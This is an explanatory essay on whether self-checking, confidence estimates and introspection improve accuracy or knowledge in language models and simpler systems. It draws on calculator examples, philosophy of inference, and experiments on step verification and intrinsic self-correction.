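# Whether self-checking and introspection give an AI system an epistemic advantage over simpler systems

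## What self-checking is, and what would count as an advantage

In artificial intelligence, self-checking is any step in which a system assesses its own output or reasoning, whether or not it then changes anything. A chatbot is self-checking when it reviews a draft answer before replying, puts "90% sure" beside a date, or describes its own internal processes. Computer scientists hope self-checking will reduce errors. Psychologists have long studied people's judgments about their own memory and reasoning, which they call metacognition. Philosophers ask whether a belief that has passed its holder's own scrutiny amounts to better knowledge. The question common to all three fields is whether self-checking gives a system an epistemic advantage, which means doing better than some simpler system at reaching truth, at telling truth from error, or at knowing and understanding.

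Checking its own work doesn't always give a system an advantage. Suppose three calculators have the same defect. Their adding circuits don't carry from the units column to the tens, so they compute 47 + 38 as 75 instead of 85. The first calculator prints 75. The second repeats the addition, gets 75 again, and prints it with a tick. The third subtracts 38 from 75 on a separate, working circuit, gets 37 instead of 47, and shows an error sign. The second and third calculators both checked themselves, but the second's check was worthless because it used the same broken circuit as the original addition.

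Something very similar happened with Intel's Pentium processor. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, the chip designer Tim Coe (1994) described dividing 4195835 by 3145727 on a PC, then multiplying the result by 3145727. He should have got 4195835 back, but he got 4195579, which is 256 too low. The chip divides using a fixed table, and Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains that five entries were missing from it, which caused errors in about one in 40 billion random single-precision divisions. Repeating the division would have repeated the error, but multiplying back exposed it. The test does need some tolerance. Andrew Schulman, introducing Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, tried it on a cheap calculator without the fault and got a result 0.2 too low, purely because of rounding. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building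 such checkers into chips and called the result "self-monitoring" hardware.

### Language models and the text they write before answering

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs on a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected nodes, where the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations, which are the numbers the nodes compute and pass on while the network processes a particular input, change from one question to the next. In the calculator, the weights correspond to the wiring and the activations to the voltages during one sum.

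Unlike an ordinary calculator, a language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, because the program usually picks each token partly at random, using probabilities that the network assigns. Repetition can therefore help in a way it couldn't with the broken adder. If a calculator slips at random on one sum in ten, but does each sum three times and prints the majority result, it will be right at least 97% of the time. Majority voting only helps if the errors vary from one try to the next.

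After the first stage of training, developers often use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually clear account of how this works. The Chinese company took a model that had only been through the first stage and set it problems with checkable answers. For each problem it drew sixteen attempts and scored each by rule: was the final answer correct, and did the reasoning sit in its own marked-off block before the answer? It then turned each attempt's reward *r* into a relative score,

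A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Leaving the format reward aside, if four attempts in sixteen are right, each of those four gets about +1.7 and each of the wrong ones about −0.6. No part of the reward depended on whether the model checked its work. A habit of checking could spread only by turning up more often in attempts that ended well.

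Models with this kind of training are called reasoning models, and the working they write before the answer is called the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* includes a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube", then goes through the riddle line by line and concludes that the answer fits. A reasoning model first lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. The text that looks most like a check is in the wrong answer. It comes after the model has already given its answer, and it wrongly describes a sugar cube as dark.

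Text that looks like self-checking is poor evidence that a model is checking its work. DeepSeek-AI reported that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent during training, and used the term "aha moment" for a passage in which the model breaks off to re-evaluate a solution. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced that word through the training histories of many openly released models. In 18 reward-based training runs that began from models that hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word when developers trained them on other models' written reasoning. These results show that models can improve greatly without announcing that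 they are checking, and that they can learn the vocabulary of self-correction by imitation. The models in the 17 runs may still have checked their work without saying so.

### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter about how people manage their own learning, gives a standard psychological account of self-regulation. It divides thinking into two levels. The object-level does the task, such as memorising a word. The meta-level holds a model of how the object-level is doing, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops something at the object-level.

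In the calculator, "47 + 38 = 75" is a first-order judgment about numbers, and "That result is wrong" is a second-order judgment about the first. Producing the second-order judgment is monitoring. If the error sign then makes the machine redo the sum on a spare circuit, that is control. Nelson and Narens point out that monitoring and control can each exist without the other. They call a mechanism that has information but no influence "spylike". A calculator that only lights an error sign is spylike, because it detects the mistake but doesn't produce the right answer. A calculator that switched to the spare circuit every third sum, regardless of whether its results were right, would have control without monitoring.

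A complete loop of monitoring and control can still perform badly. Nelson and Narens cite an earlier experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would get it 100% right on a coming test, then recalled 49%. The participants stopped studying when they felt sure, but their monitoring was wrong. Nelson and Narens advise treating introspective reports as an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need to be measured. They add that a distorted report still matters because the system may act on it.

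In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply the same loop to language models, and rightly complain that many papers use "metacognition" for any prompt that asks a model to revise its answer. In some of the studies they review, a model's internal activity carries information about how hard a task will be, but the model doesn't adapt its behaviour to it, which is at best monitoring without control. The survey also reports a more sceptical view, that apparent metacognition in these models is a by-product of copying text in which people reflect on their thinking. The history of "wait" gives this view some support as far as the wording goes, but leaves open whether the wording, once acquired, has any useful effect.

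### Kinds of self-check, and checks from outside

In the simplest self-check, the model receives its own answer as fresh input, with or without a hint about what to look for, and writes an assessment or a revised answer. Because the same weights produce the answer and the review, the review may repeat the original error, as a calculator would if it ran the same faulty calculation twice. Experiments have also found that this kind of check sometimes lowers accuracy. A calculator that drops every carry and borrow shows both problems. It adds 47 and 38 and gets 75. When it checks that sum by subtraction, it computes 75 − 38 = 47, which matches, so the error passes. Given the right sum, 85, it computes 85 − 38 = 57, which doesn't match, so it rejects a correct answer. Subtraction isn't an independent check on this machine's addition because both operations have the same kind of fault.

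A confidence estimate indicates how likely an answer is to be right, without changing the answer. It may be a number the model writes, a phrase like "probably", or a figure that researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated. These estimates can differ for the same answer.

The third kind of self-check is a report on internal states, which describes the processing itself. Suppose the faulty calculator displays "carried 1" next to 75. If the message comes from the carry circuit, it is a report of what happened inside, accurate or not. If a separate part prints it whenever the units digits add up to more than nine, anyone could have produced the same message from the question alone, and it would appear even though the carry was lost. Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty telling these cases apart, and they disagree about how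 much "introspection" requires beyond a correct report.

An outside check uses something other than the model to judge the model's output. When DeepSeek-AI rewarded programs, a compiler could run them against prepared test cases, and a program that failed its tests failed no matter how persuasive the reasoning that preceded it. Such checks often take much less effort than the work they examine. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, a guide from 2020, gives the example of a complicated sorting routine. One can confirm that the output is in order and has the right number of items without knowing how the routine works. But such checks are usually incomplete, and these two tests would pass a sorted list in which the routine had replaced one item with another.

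Whether a check counts as "outside" depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Current AI products generally wrap a model in software that prepares its input, runs tools and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. A compiler in the harness is an outside check on the model but an internal component of the product. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues similarly that one has to name the boundary before discussing self-modification, and that widening it changes which system is being discussed without giving the original part any new power. It would therefore be a mistake to credit a model with good self-assessment because the model and a compiler together catch its bugs.

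In practice the two are often mixed. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a mathematics paper, describes how an AI system was told to design tests of its own output. The system first tried new methods on solved problems, which exposed a defective library routine and a sign error. It also ran variants that should fail, to make sure its tests could detect failure. Where feasible, it computed a quantity twice by routes "sharing no machinery", like a calculator that checks its addition by subtracting on separate circuits.

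### Three senses of advantage

In the first sense of epistemic advantage, a system gives more right answers. A test of whether self-checking provides this advantage should compare it with a simpler method that uses the same amount of computation, not just with the model's own first answer, because self-checking uses extra computation. For example, DeepSeek-AI reports that training raised its model's single-answer accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Drawing several answers and keeping the most common one raised accuracy to 86.7%, using only counting and no judgment about any answer. A self-checking method that scored 82% would beat the first answer but do worse than choosing the most common one. Reporting only the comparison with the first answer would credit reflection with the value of extra computation.

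A system has an advantage in the second sense if it can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It can do this without getting any more answers right, as the calculator with the error sign does, and this is useful because a user can discard or recheck the flagged answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, which is how well confidence tells right answers from wrong ones, from calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A calculator that gets nine sums in ten right and prints "90%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

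Measuring sensitivity takes two numbers. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions, some entirely correct and some with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word like "wait" or "hmm" followed within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of planted errors that drew such a word, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages that did. Signal detection theory combines them as

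d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. An alarm with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. So does one with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The second alarm catches more errors mainly because it goes off more readily, and a separate measure tracks that readiness. In one family of models that Kou and colleagues followed, training by reward pushed both up: the words became better at picking out errors and also came more freely where there were none.

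The simpler system that self-checking has to beat here is a rule or classifier applied by an outsider. If the calculator drops every carry, the rule "distrust any sum with a carry in it" catches all its errors with no false alarms, and the subtraction test adds nothing. If it drops one carry in ten, the rule flags nine correct sums for every wrong one, and the subtraction test is far better. A language model's confidence has to pass the same comparison. An outsider can also see that a question looks hard, so if the model's confidence merely follows apparent difficulty, it gives the user no information that an outsider couldn't.

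The third sense of advantage is a better grade of knowledge or understanding. Suppose someone repairs the adding circuit, so that the plain calculator and the one that checks its sums by subtracting are both right every time. Does the one that checks know or understand better that 47 + 38 is 85? The two systems have to be equally accurate, because otherwise any superiority might just be an advantage in the first sense. Since their scores are the same, the question has to be answered with philosophical arguments.

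People make three claims about self-checking, and each needs different evidence. The first is that a system that deliberately tests its answers is doing something different in kind from one that only emits them by rote. The second is that checking makes a system more reliable. Experiments can test this claim in the first two senses, and it may well be true of some checks and false of others. The third is that even thorough checking is not enough for understanding, since the subtracting calculator can verify every sum it prints without any grasp of what a number is. Someone can accept all three claims, or accept the second and reject the first on the view that a check is more rote output that happens to be useful.

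## A parrot, a lookup table and a system that checks: how deliberate checking differs from rote output

Philosophers use a parrot to explain what rote output lacks. Suppose someone trains the bird to say "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a person would. In *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, Brandom uses this case to explain an account of observation he finds in an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars. The parrot and the person share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to respond to one kind of thing differently from others. Even simple things have such dispositions, including thermostats, land mines and iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

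The person can also reason with the report. From "That's red" she can conclude that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green. If asked for a reason, she can say that it's scarlet. For Brandom, a report applies a concept only if it can serve as a premise and as a conclusion in this way. Grasping the concept is the practical ability to tell what follows from the report, what supports it and what rules it out. A listener can draw conclusions from the parrot's squawk, as an engineer can from a gauge, but the parrot can't. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom adds that anyone who makes a claim takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged.

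The same skill lets people check their own reports. Brandom retells Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop and reliably tells green ties from blue ones in daylight. When the shop gets electric lights, John finds that some ties he calls green indoors turn out to be blue outside. He still feels inclined to say "green", but he now knows when not to trust his eyes, so he learns to say "It looks green" instead. Brandom interprets this as withholding the claim that the tie is green. Someone could train a parrot to keep quiet under electric light, and its behaviour would then resemble John's, but John can also give the bad light as his reason for taking the tie outside.

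One worry about Brandom's answer is that giving reasons is itself verbal behaviour. A large enough stock of ready-made responses might cover that too.

### Block's lookup table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that replies only from recorded conversations. A very large team of programmers starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number because English has a finite number of words. They pick out and record the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking how a particular person would reply. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each later sentence, it finds the conversations that match the whole exchange so far and prints the next line of one of them.

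The machine would give reasons on request, and anyone reading its replies would think it knew that red things are coloured. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

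Nobody could build the machine. Block cites a rough estimate that it would need 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Because that claim is about what intelligence is, he argues, a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

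Suppose the programmers make Aunt Bertha a careful person. Asked for 47 + 38, the machine prints, "75. Wait, let me check. No, it's 85." It retrieved the whole reply from the tape, including the mistake and the correction, and did no arithmetic. A thoughtful pause would not prove that the machine had checked its answer either. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) points out that a convincing table would also have to store a time for each character, so that Aunt Bertha takes longer over a division than over an addition.

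McDermott thinks that Block dismisses the table too quickly. If cognitive scientists ever write a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert that program into a table, without a team of people thinking up the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This is a serious objection to the toaster remark. But it doesn't make the words "let me check" better evidence, since the machine prints them without adding or comparing anything at the time.

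### A test for a real check

A check is real only if its verdict depends on whether the answer is right and affects what the system does next. The check can make mistakes, but the system must be more likely to reject a wrong answer than the right answer it replaced. The system must also act differently after a rejection than after an acceptance, even if it only shows the user a warning. The calculator that repeats its sum on the same broken circuit fails the first condition, because it marks the wrong answer, 75, as correct just as readily as it would the right answer, 85.

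A real check may not change an answer that is already right, which makes some experiments on language models hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in reasoning models' chains of thought had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Many of those steps may have been empty words, but some could have been real checks that found nothing wrong, and removing those would also leave the answer unchanged. A better experiment is to plant an error and see whether the verdict changes, as Kou and colleagues did when they measured how often "wait" followed a faulty calculation.

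Surprisingly, Block's machine can pass this test. Suppose it prints 85 for 47 + 38, but a fault changes the figure to 75 in its record of the conversation. When the interrogator asks, "Are you sure?", the machine searches for stored conversations that match everything in its record, including its own replies. It therefore looks for ones that contain 75, and if the programmers made Aunt Bertha good at catching her slips, it prints a correction and passes. McDermott describes a more compact table that could hold identical conversations as long as nothing went wrong. It looks up replies using only the interrogator's messages, because those already determine what the machine will have said. It would give the same reply to "Are you sure?" whether its record showed 85 or 75, so it fails.

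The test depends on how a system works, so nobody can apply it just by reading the output. It is also only a minimum requirement. Block's original machine passes because its programmers worked out in advance which answers needed correcting, and passing doesn't make it any more intelligent.

### Whether reasoning already contains a check

On one prominent view, a system counts as reasoning only if it assesses each step as it takes it, so that every inference contains a small self-check.

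Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, defends this view with the example of a habitually depressed person. Whenever this person thinks "I am having so much fun", the next thought is "But there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought, because of its content, causes the second, but the person isn't reasoning. Boghossian's explanation is that the person doesn't take the first thought to support the second. The fact that fun is poor evidence of suffering wouldn't explain it, because bad reasoning is still reasoning. His Taking condition says that a transition is an inference only if the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Taking is a second-order judgment because it is about a step between first-order judgments.

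Boghossian is replying to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who thinks first-order processes are enough for reasoning and doubts that reflection makes people's beliefs more reliable. Kornblith contrasts a frog, which will swallow one pellet of birdshot after another as if they were flies, with a piping plover. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest. If the same person walks by every day without disturbing the nest, it stops pretending for that person but not for strangers. Kornblith considers this flexible combination of new and stored information to be reasoning, and thinks the bird can do it without thoughts about its thoughts.

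Boghossian answers that the plover may just have a longer built-in rule than the frog, with an exception for individuals that have proved harmless. He says that transitions that depend on content are common and that even an alarm system makes them. He also argues from responsibility, since we blame people for reasoning badly but not for how they breathe, although breathing also responds to information about the blood. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he uses the same consideration to exclude "machine inferences", because we hold a machine's designers or users responsible, not the machine. By this standard, a language model's self-checks wouldn't count as inferences however many errors they caught. That is a reason to be careful with the word "reasoning", but it doesn't affect whether the checks work.

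The best-known objection to the Taking condition is that it leads to an infinite regress, a problem that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose someone infers *q* from *p*, and the inference requires a belief that *p* supports *q*. Kornblith points out that this belief must play a part in the reasoning, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish reasoning from mere causation. But if the thinker reasons from the belief, that is another inference, which requires a third-order belief that *p* and the second-order belief together support *q*. The third-order belief requires a fourth-order one, and so on, so the thinker never reaches *q*.

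Boghossian replies that taking doesn't have to act as an extra premise. A tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. When the ball arrives, the intention guides the stroke without the player inferring anything from it. Taking could guide a thinker in the same way. To explain how the thinker comes to take *p* to support *q*, Boghossian appeals to intuition, a direct impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This stops the regress, but most everyday inferences are quick and involve no conscious thought about support, so Boghossian has to say that the taking in those cases is tacit. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) set a weaker requirement in *Inferential Transitions*. They argue that a transition between thoughts already involves implicit taking if it follows a rule built into the architecture of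 the mind.

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes a view between Kornblith's and Boghossian's. He suggests that each step of conscious reasoning comes with a feeling of reliability or unreliability. For example, one argument about a card is "If it's green at the top, then it's red at the bottom; it's green at the top, so it's red at the bottom." Another is "If it's blue at the top, then it's yellow at the bottom; it isn't yellow at the bottom, so it isn't blue at the top." Both are valid, but most people find the first easier, and Shea thinks they feel surer of the step. When the feeling of reliability is weak, a thinker is more likely to stop, reconsider or look for more information. Experience adjusts these feelings, for example when a pattern of reasoning leads to contradictions or other people object to it.

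This feeling is a form of monitoring, but the thinker needs no concept of reliability or support to have it. It involves no second-order belief, so the regress doesn't start. It would also pass the test for a real check if Shea is right that it roughly tracks how reliable a pattern of inference is and affects what the thinker does next. The evidence for the feeling is indirect. Psychologists have found similar signals for perception and memory, with good evidence of such monitoring in infants and other animals. In studies of reasoning, however, psychologists have mostly measured how right a conclusion feels, not how reliable the step to it feels. Shea takes no position on whether the feeling is part of what makes a step an inference.

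Researchers who study AI have mostly not addressed these questions. A 2026 conference paper, *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, criticizes work on whether a chain of thought reflects the underlying computation for doing little to define reasoning. But the regress has a practical counterpart for machines. A system that had to check every step, including every step of its checking, would never finish. Any checker must therefore rely at some point on an unchecked process, which raises the question of how good that process has to be.

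### Small transformers trained to verify their steps

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) answered that question for a simple case. They trained very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million weights and used no natural language. In multiplication, each step removes a digit from one of the numbers and adds the matching amount to a running total. After each step, the same network marks the step with a tick or a cross. If it gives a cross, it discards the step and tries again from the same place; otherwise it continues. To teach this checking, the researchers had a rule-based program label the steps in each network's attempts as right or wrong, then trained the network to predict the labels.

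Suppose the network proposes a correct step with probability μ. Let e₊ be the share of wrong steps that it accepts, and e₋ the share of right steps that it rejects. Without checking, a problem with *n* steps comes out right with probability μⁿ. With checking, the network keeps trying until it accepts something, so the chance that the accepted step is right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

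Yu and colleagues prove that checking raises accuracy exactly when the checker's two error rates, e₊ and e₋, add up to less than 1. If μ, the chance of getting a step right without checking, is 80%, a ten-step problem comes out right about 11% of the time. A checker that makes each kind of error 20% of the time raises this to about 55%. A checker that flips a coin leaves it at 11%, and one that makes each kind of error 60% of the time lowers it to about 4%.

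The condition e₊ + e₋ < 1 means that the checker rejects wrong steps more often than right ones, which is the first half of the test for a real check. This condition is easy to meet, but the proof also assumes unlimited attempts and error rates that don't change between attempts.

Those assumptions mattered. The table gives results for multiplications in which the longer number has six to eight digits. "Reward" refers to a later stage of training.

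| Network | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking | Wrong steps accepted (e₊) | Right steps rejected (e₋) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million weights, before reward | 52.7% | 44.6% | 3.8% | 37.6% |
| 4 million, before reward | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| 16 million, before reward | 65.2% | 76.7% | 1.4% | 13.9% |
| 4 million, after reward | 73.6% | 77.0% | 55.5% | 1.8% |
| 16 million, after reward | 75.2% | 81.1% | 9.3% | 1.1% |

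Checking helped the two larger networks but made the smallest one worse, even though its error rates add up to only about 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its high rate of false rejections (e₋). A rejection may mean that the network handles that position badly, in which case the next attempt is less likely to succeed. They show that checking then helps only if e₋ is lower than the simple condition requires.

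On problems outside the training range, the checker could fail almost completely. On multiplications with nine or ten digits, the largest network rejected 86% of its correct steps, and its accuracy was about 1% with or without checking.

Checking helped more with Sudoku, particularly when the network could go back. After several rejections in a row at one position, it abandoned the previous step as well. On the harder puzzles of the kind it trained on, the 4-million-weight network solved 5.2% without checking, 16.9% with simple retries and 45.7% when it could go back. For these figures, the network judged each part of a step separately instead of giving the whole step one verdict. Going back didn't help with multiplication. Yu and colleagues explain that a wrong Sudoku board visibly breaks a rule, for example by having two sevens in the same row, whereas an error in a running total can only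 be found by redoing the earlier work.

Learning to check also improved the networks when they weren't checking. The smallest network got only 2.0% of the six-to-eight-digit multiplications right after ordinary training. After it was also trained on ticks and crosses, it got 52.7% right with checking switched off. Switching checking on lowered that score by eight points. The self-checking network still did much better than the original, so someone comparing the two could wrongly credit the checks with the improvement. The study compares checking with a single unchecked attempt, not with a vote among several, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

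Yu and colleagues then trained the networks by rewarding only correct final answers, using the same group-based method as DeepSeek-AI. Accuracy on the long multiplications rose considerably, but the gain from checking fell from 5.3 points to 3.4 for the 4-million-weight network and from 11.5 to 5.9 for the largest. The networks now rejected very few correct steps, but they accepted more wrong ones. The 4-million-weight network accepted over half of its wrong steps, up from 2.4%. Its d′, which measures how well a checker separates errors from correct work, fell from about 2.7 to 2.0, while the largest network's rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.6. Across the whole study, the rate of rejecting correct steps (e₋) fell by more than five points in 25 comparisons, and the rate of accepting wrong steps (e₊) rose in 20 of them.

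The researchers' explanation is that a false rejection wastes one of the limited attempts available during training. Accepting more steps of every kind avoids this waste. The network can learn to do that by adjusting a few weights near its output, which is much easier than learning to recognise errors better.

Reward could also make checking more frequent. In another experiment, the researchers let the networks skip the check. When they sampled attempts with more randomness than usual during training, the 4-million-weight network came to check its multiplications often, especially the hard ones. With ordinary sampling, it still checked rarely. The researchers then replaced the network's verdicts with those of an artificial checker that passed 10% of wrong steps in every test, and varied how many correct steps it rejected. When the checker rejected 10% of correct steps, the network came to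 use it on 59.8% of steps. When it rejected 40%, the network stopped using it altogether, although such a checker still satisfies the condition in the proof. How often a trained system checks itself therefore depends partly on how much checking hindered it during training, and is a poor guide on its own to how well the system detects errors.

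## Asking a model to reconsider its answer

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model reviews its own answer without search results, test results or any hint about whether the answer was right. It needs no special training, unlike the step-by-step checking that Yu and colleagues taught their small networks. The second answer usually replaces the first.

Several early papers reported large gains from asking a model to reconsider its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that these gains disappeared under fairer tests. They asked a model for an answer, then a critique of it, then a new answer. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge,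 the older GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

Some earlier papers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, but the gain has little practical use because anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model's. Another gain came from a poor first prompt. In a constrained-writing task, the request for a critique contained instructions that the original request had left out. When Huang and colleagues moved them into the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

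Revision also did worse than majority voting. One round of critique and revision took three calls to GPT-3.5 and scored 75.1% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues got 82.5% from an earlier version of the same model by taking the majority answer from three separate attempts.

### Recovery, harm and the break-even point

Accuracy before and after revision doesn't show what happened to individual answers. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems, its right answers fell from 191 to 183 after the first round of revision. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that GPT-4 could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

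In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracks four outcomes of revision. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong.

Only the answers that switch between right and wrong affect accuracy. Suppose a model answers *N* questions with initial accuracy *a*. It starts with *N*(1 − *a*) wrong answers, and revision adds a right answer for each one it corrects. It also starts with *Na* right answers, and revision removes each one it spoils. Dividing the gains and losses by *N* gives

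change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate.

With a recovery rate of 20% and a harm rate of 2%, revision helps a model that starts at 60% accuracy but hurts one that starts at 95%. On 1,000 questions, the first model has 400 wrong answers and 600 right ones. Revision corrects 80 of the wrong answers and spoils 12 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 6.8 points. The second model has 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. Revision corrects 10 and spoils 19, so accuracy falls by 0.9 points, even though the model is still ten times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

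Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

recovery rate / harm rate > initial accuracy / (1 − initial accuracy).

The right-hand side is 1.5 for a model that starts at 60% accuracy, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. Reitich, who derives the same condition, adds that a model starting at 95% with a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, would lose accuracy overall even if it corrected every mistake.

Revising again doesn't get around this. If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the level at which corrections and spoiled answers balance, which is recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate). In the example that level is 90.9%, so the model that starts at 60% climbs towards it and the model that starts at 95% sinks towards it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula of this kind for the accuracy after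 *t* rounds:

accuracy after *t* rounds = *U* − α^*t* (*U* − initial accuracy),

where *U* is the final level. With constant rates, α is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, or 0.78 here, so each round closes 22% of the remaining gap. Real rates probably change between rounds, because the errors that survive one revision are likely to be the stubborn ones.

### Revision in 29 open models

Zhang tested 29 models with publicly available weights on three benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Each model answered a question, then received the question again with its answer and an instruction to check that answer. Some model-benchmark pairs were missing, which left 82.

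Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 pairings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. But 12 of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point. Both small net changes and large gains can still hide many changed answers. The table gives Zhang's counts for two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
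|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The smaller model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it lost almost a fifth of its right answers. The larger model had the same recovery rate and a much lower harm rate, but its accuracy fell. Because it started at 89.3%, its recovery rate had to be more than 8.4 times its harm rate for accuracy to improve, and it was about 6.4 times. The smaller model started with so few right answers that its recovery rate only had to be more than 0.21 times its harm rate.

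The wording of the request matters too. Zhang kept the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and gave the models five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. More forceful requests to change answers increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right. A user who insists "I think you're wrong" may therefore make a model change its answers more often without making it more accurate.

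Zhang compares revision with the first answer but not with a vote, so these results don't show that reconsidering beats answering the question again from scratch.

### Choosing when to revise

A system could avoid some of the harm by revising only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang uses a gate to choose them, which is a small classifier separate from the language model. The gate uses information available after the first answer, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no", and whether the answer was in the required format. Zhang trained the gates on questions with known answers to learn which signs went with useful revisions and which with harmful ones.

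With a gate, the formula's recovery term counts only the wrong answers sent for revision, and the harm term counts only the right answers sent. Suppose the model that starts at 95% has a gate that sends 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the recovery and harm rates among those answers are still 20% and 2%, then on 1,000 questions revision corrects 6 wrong answers and makes 3.8 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises by about 0.2 points, whereas revising every answer lowered it by 0.9. Even a perfect gate, which sent every wrong answer and no right ones, would raise accuracy by only one point, because revision corrects only 10 of the 50 errors.

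Zhang's clearest success was with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its first answers on BoolQ were 80.8% accurate, and revising all of them lowered accuracy to 72.3%. With the gate, accuracy reached 86.0%, even though it let through 106 spoiled answers along with 276 corrections. This gain was unusually large. Across the 25 BoolQ runs for which Zhang summarises the full gate, the median gain over the first answer was half a percentage point.

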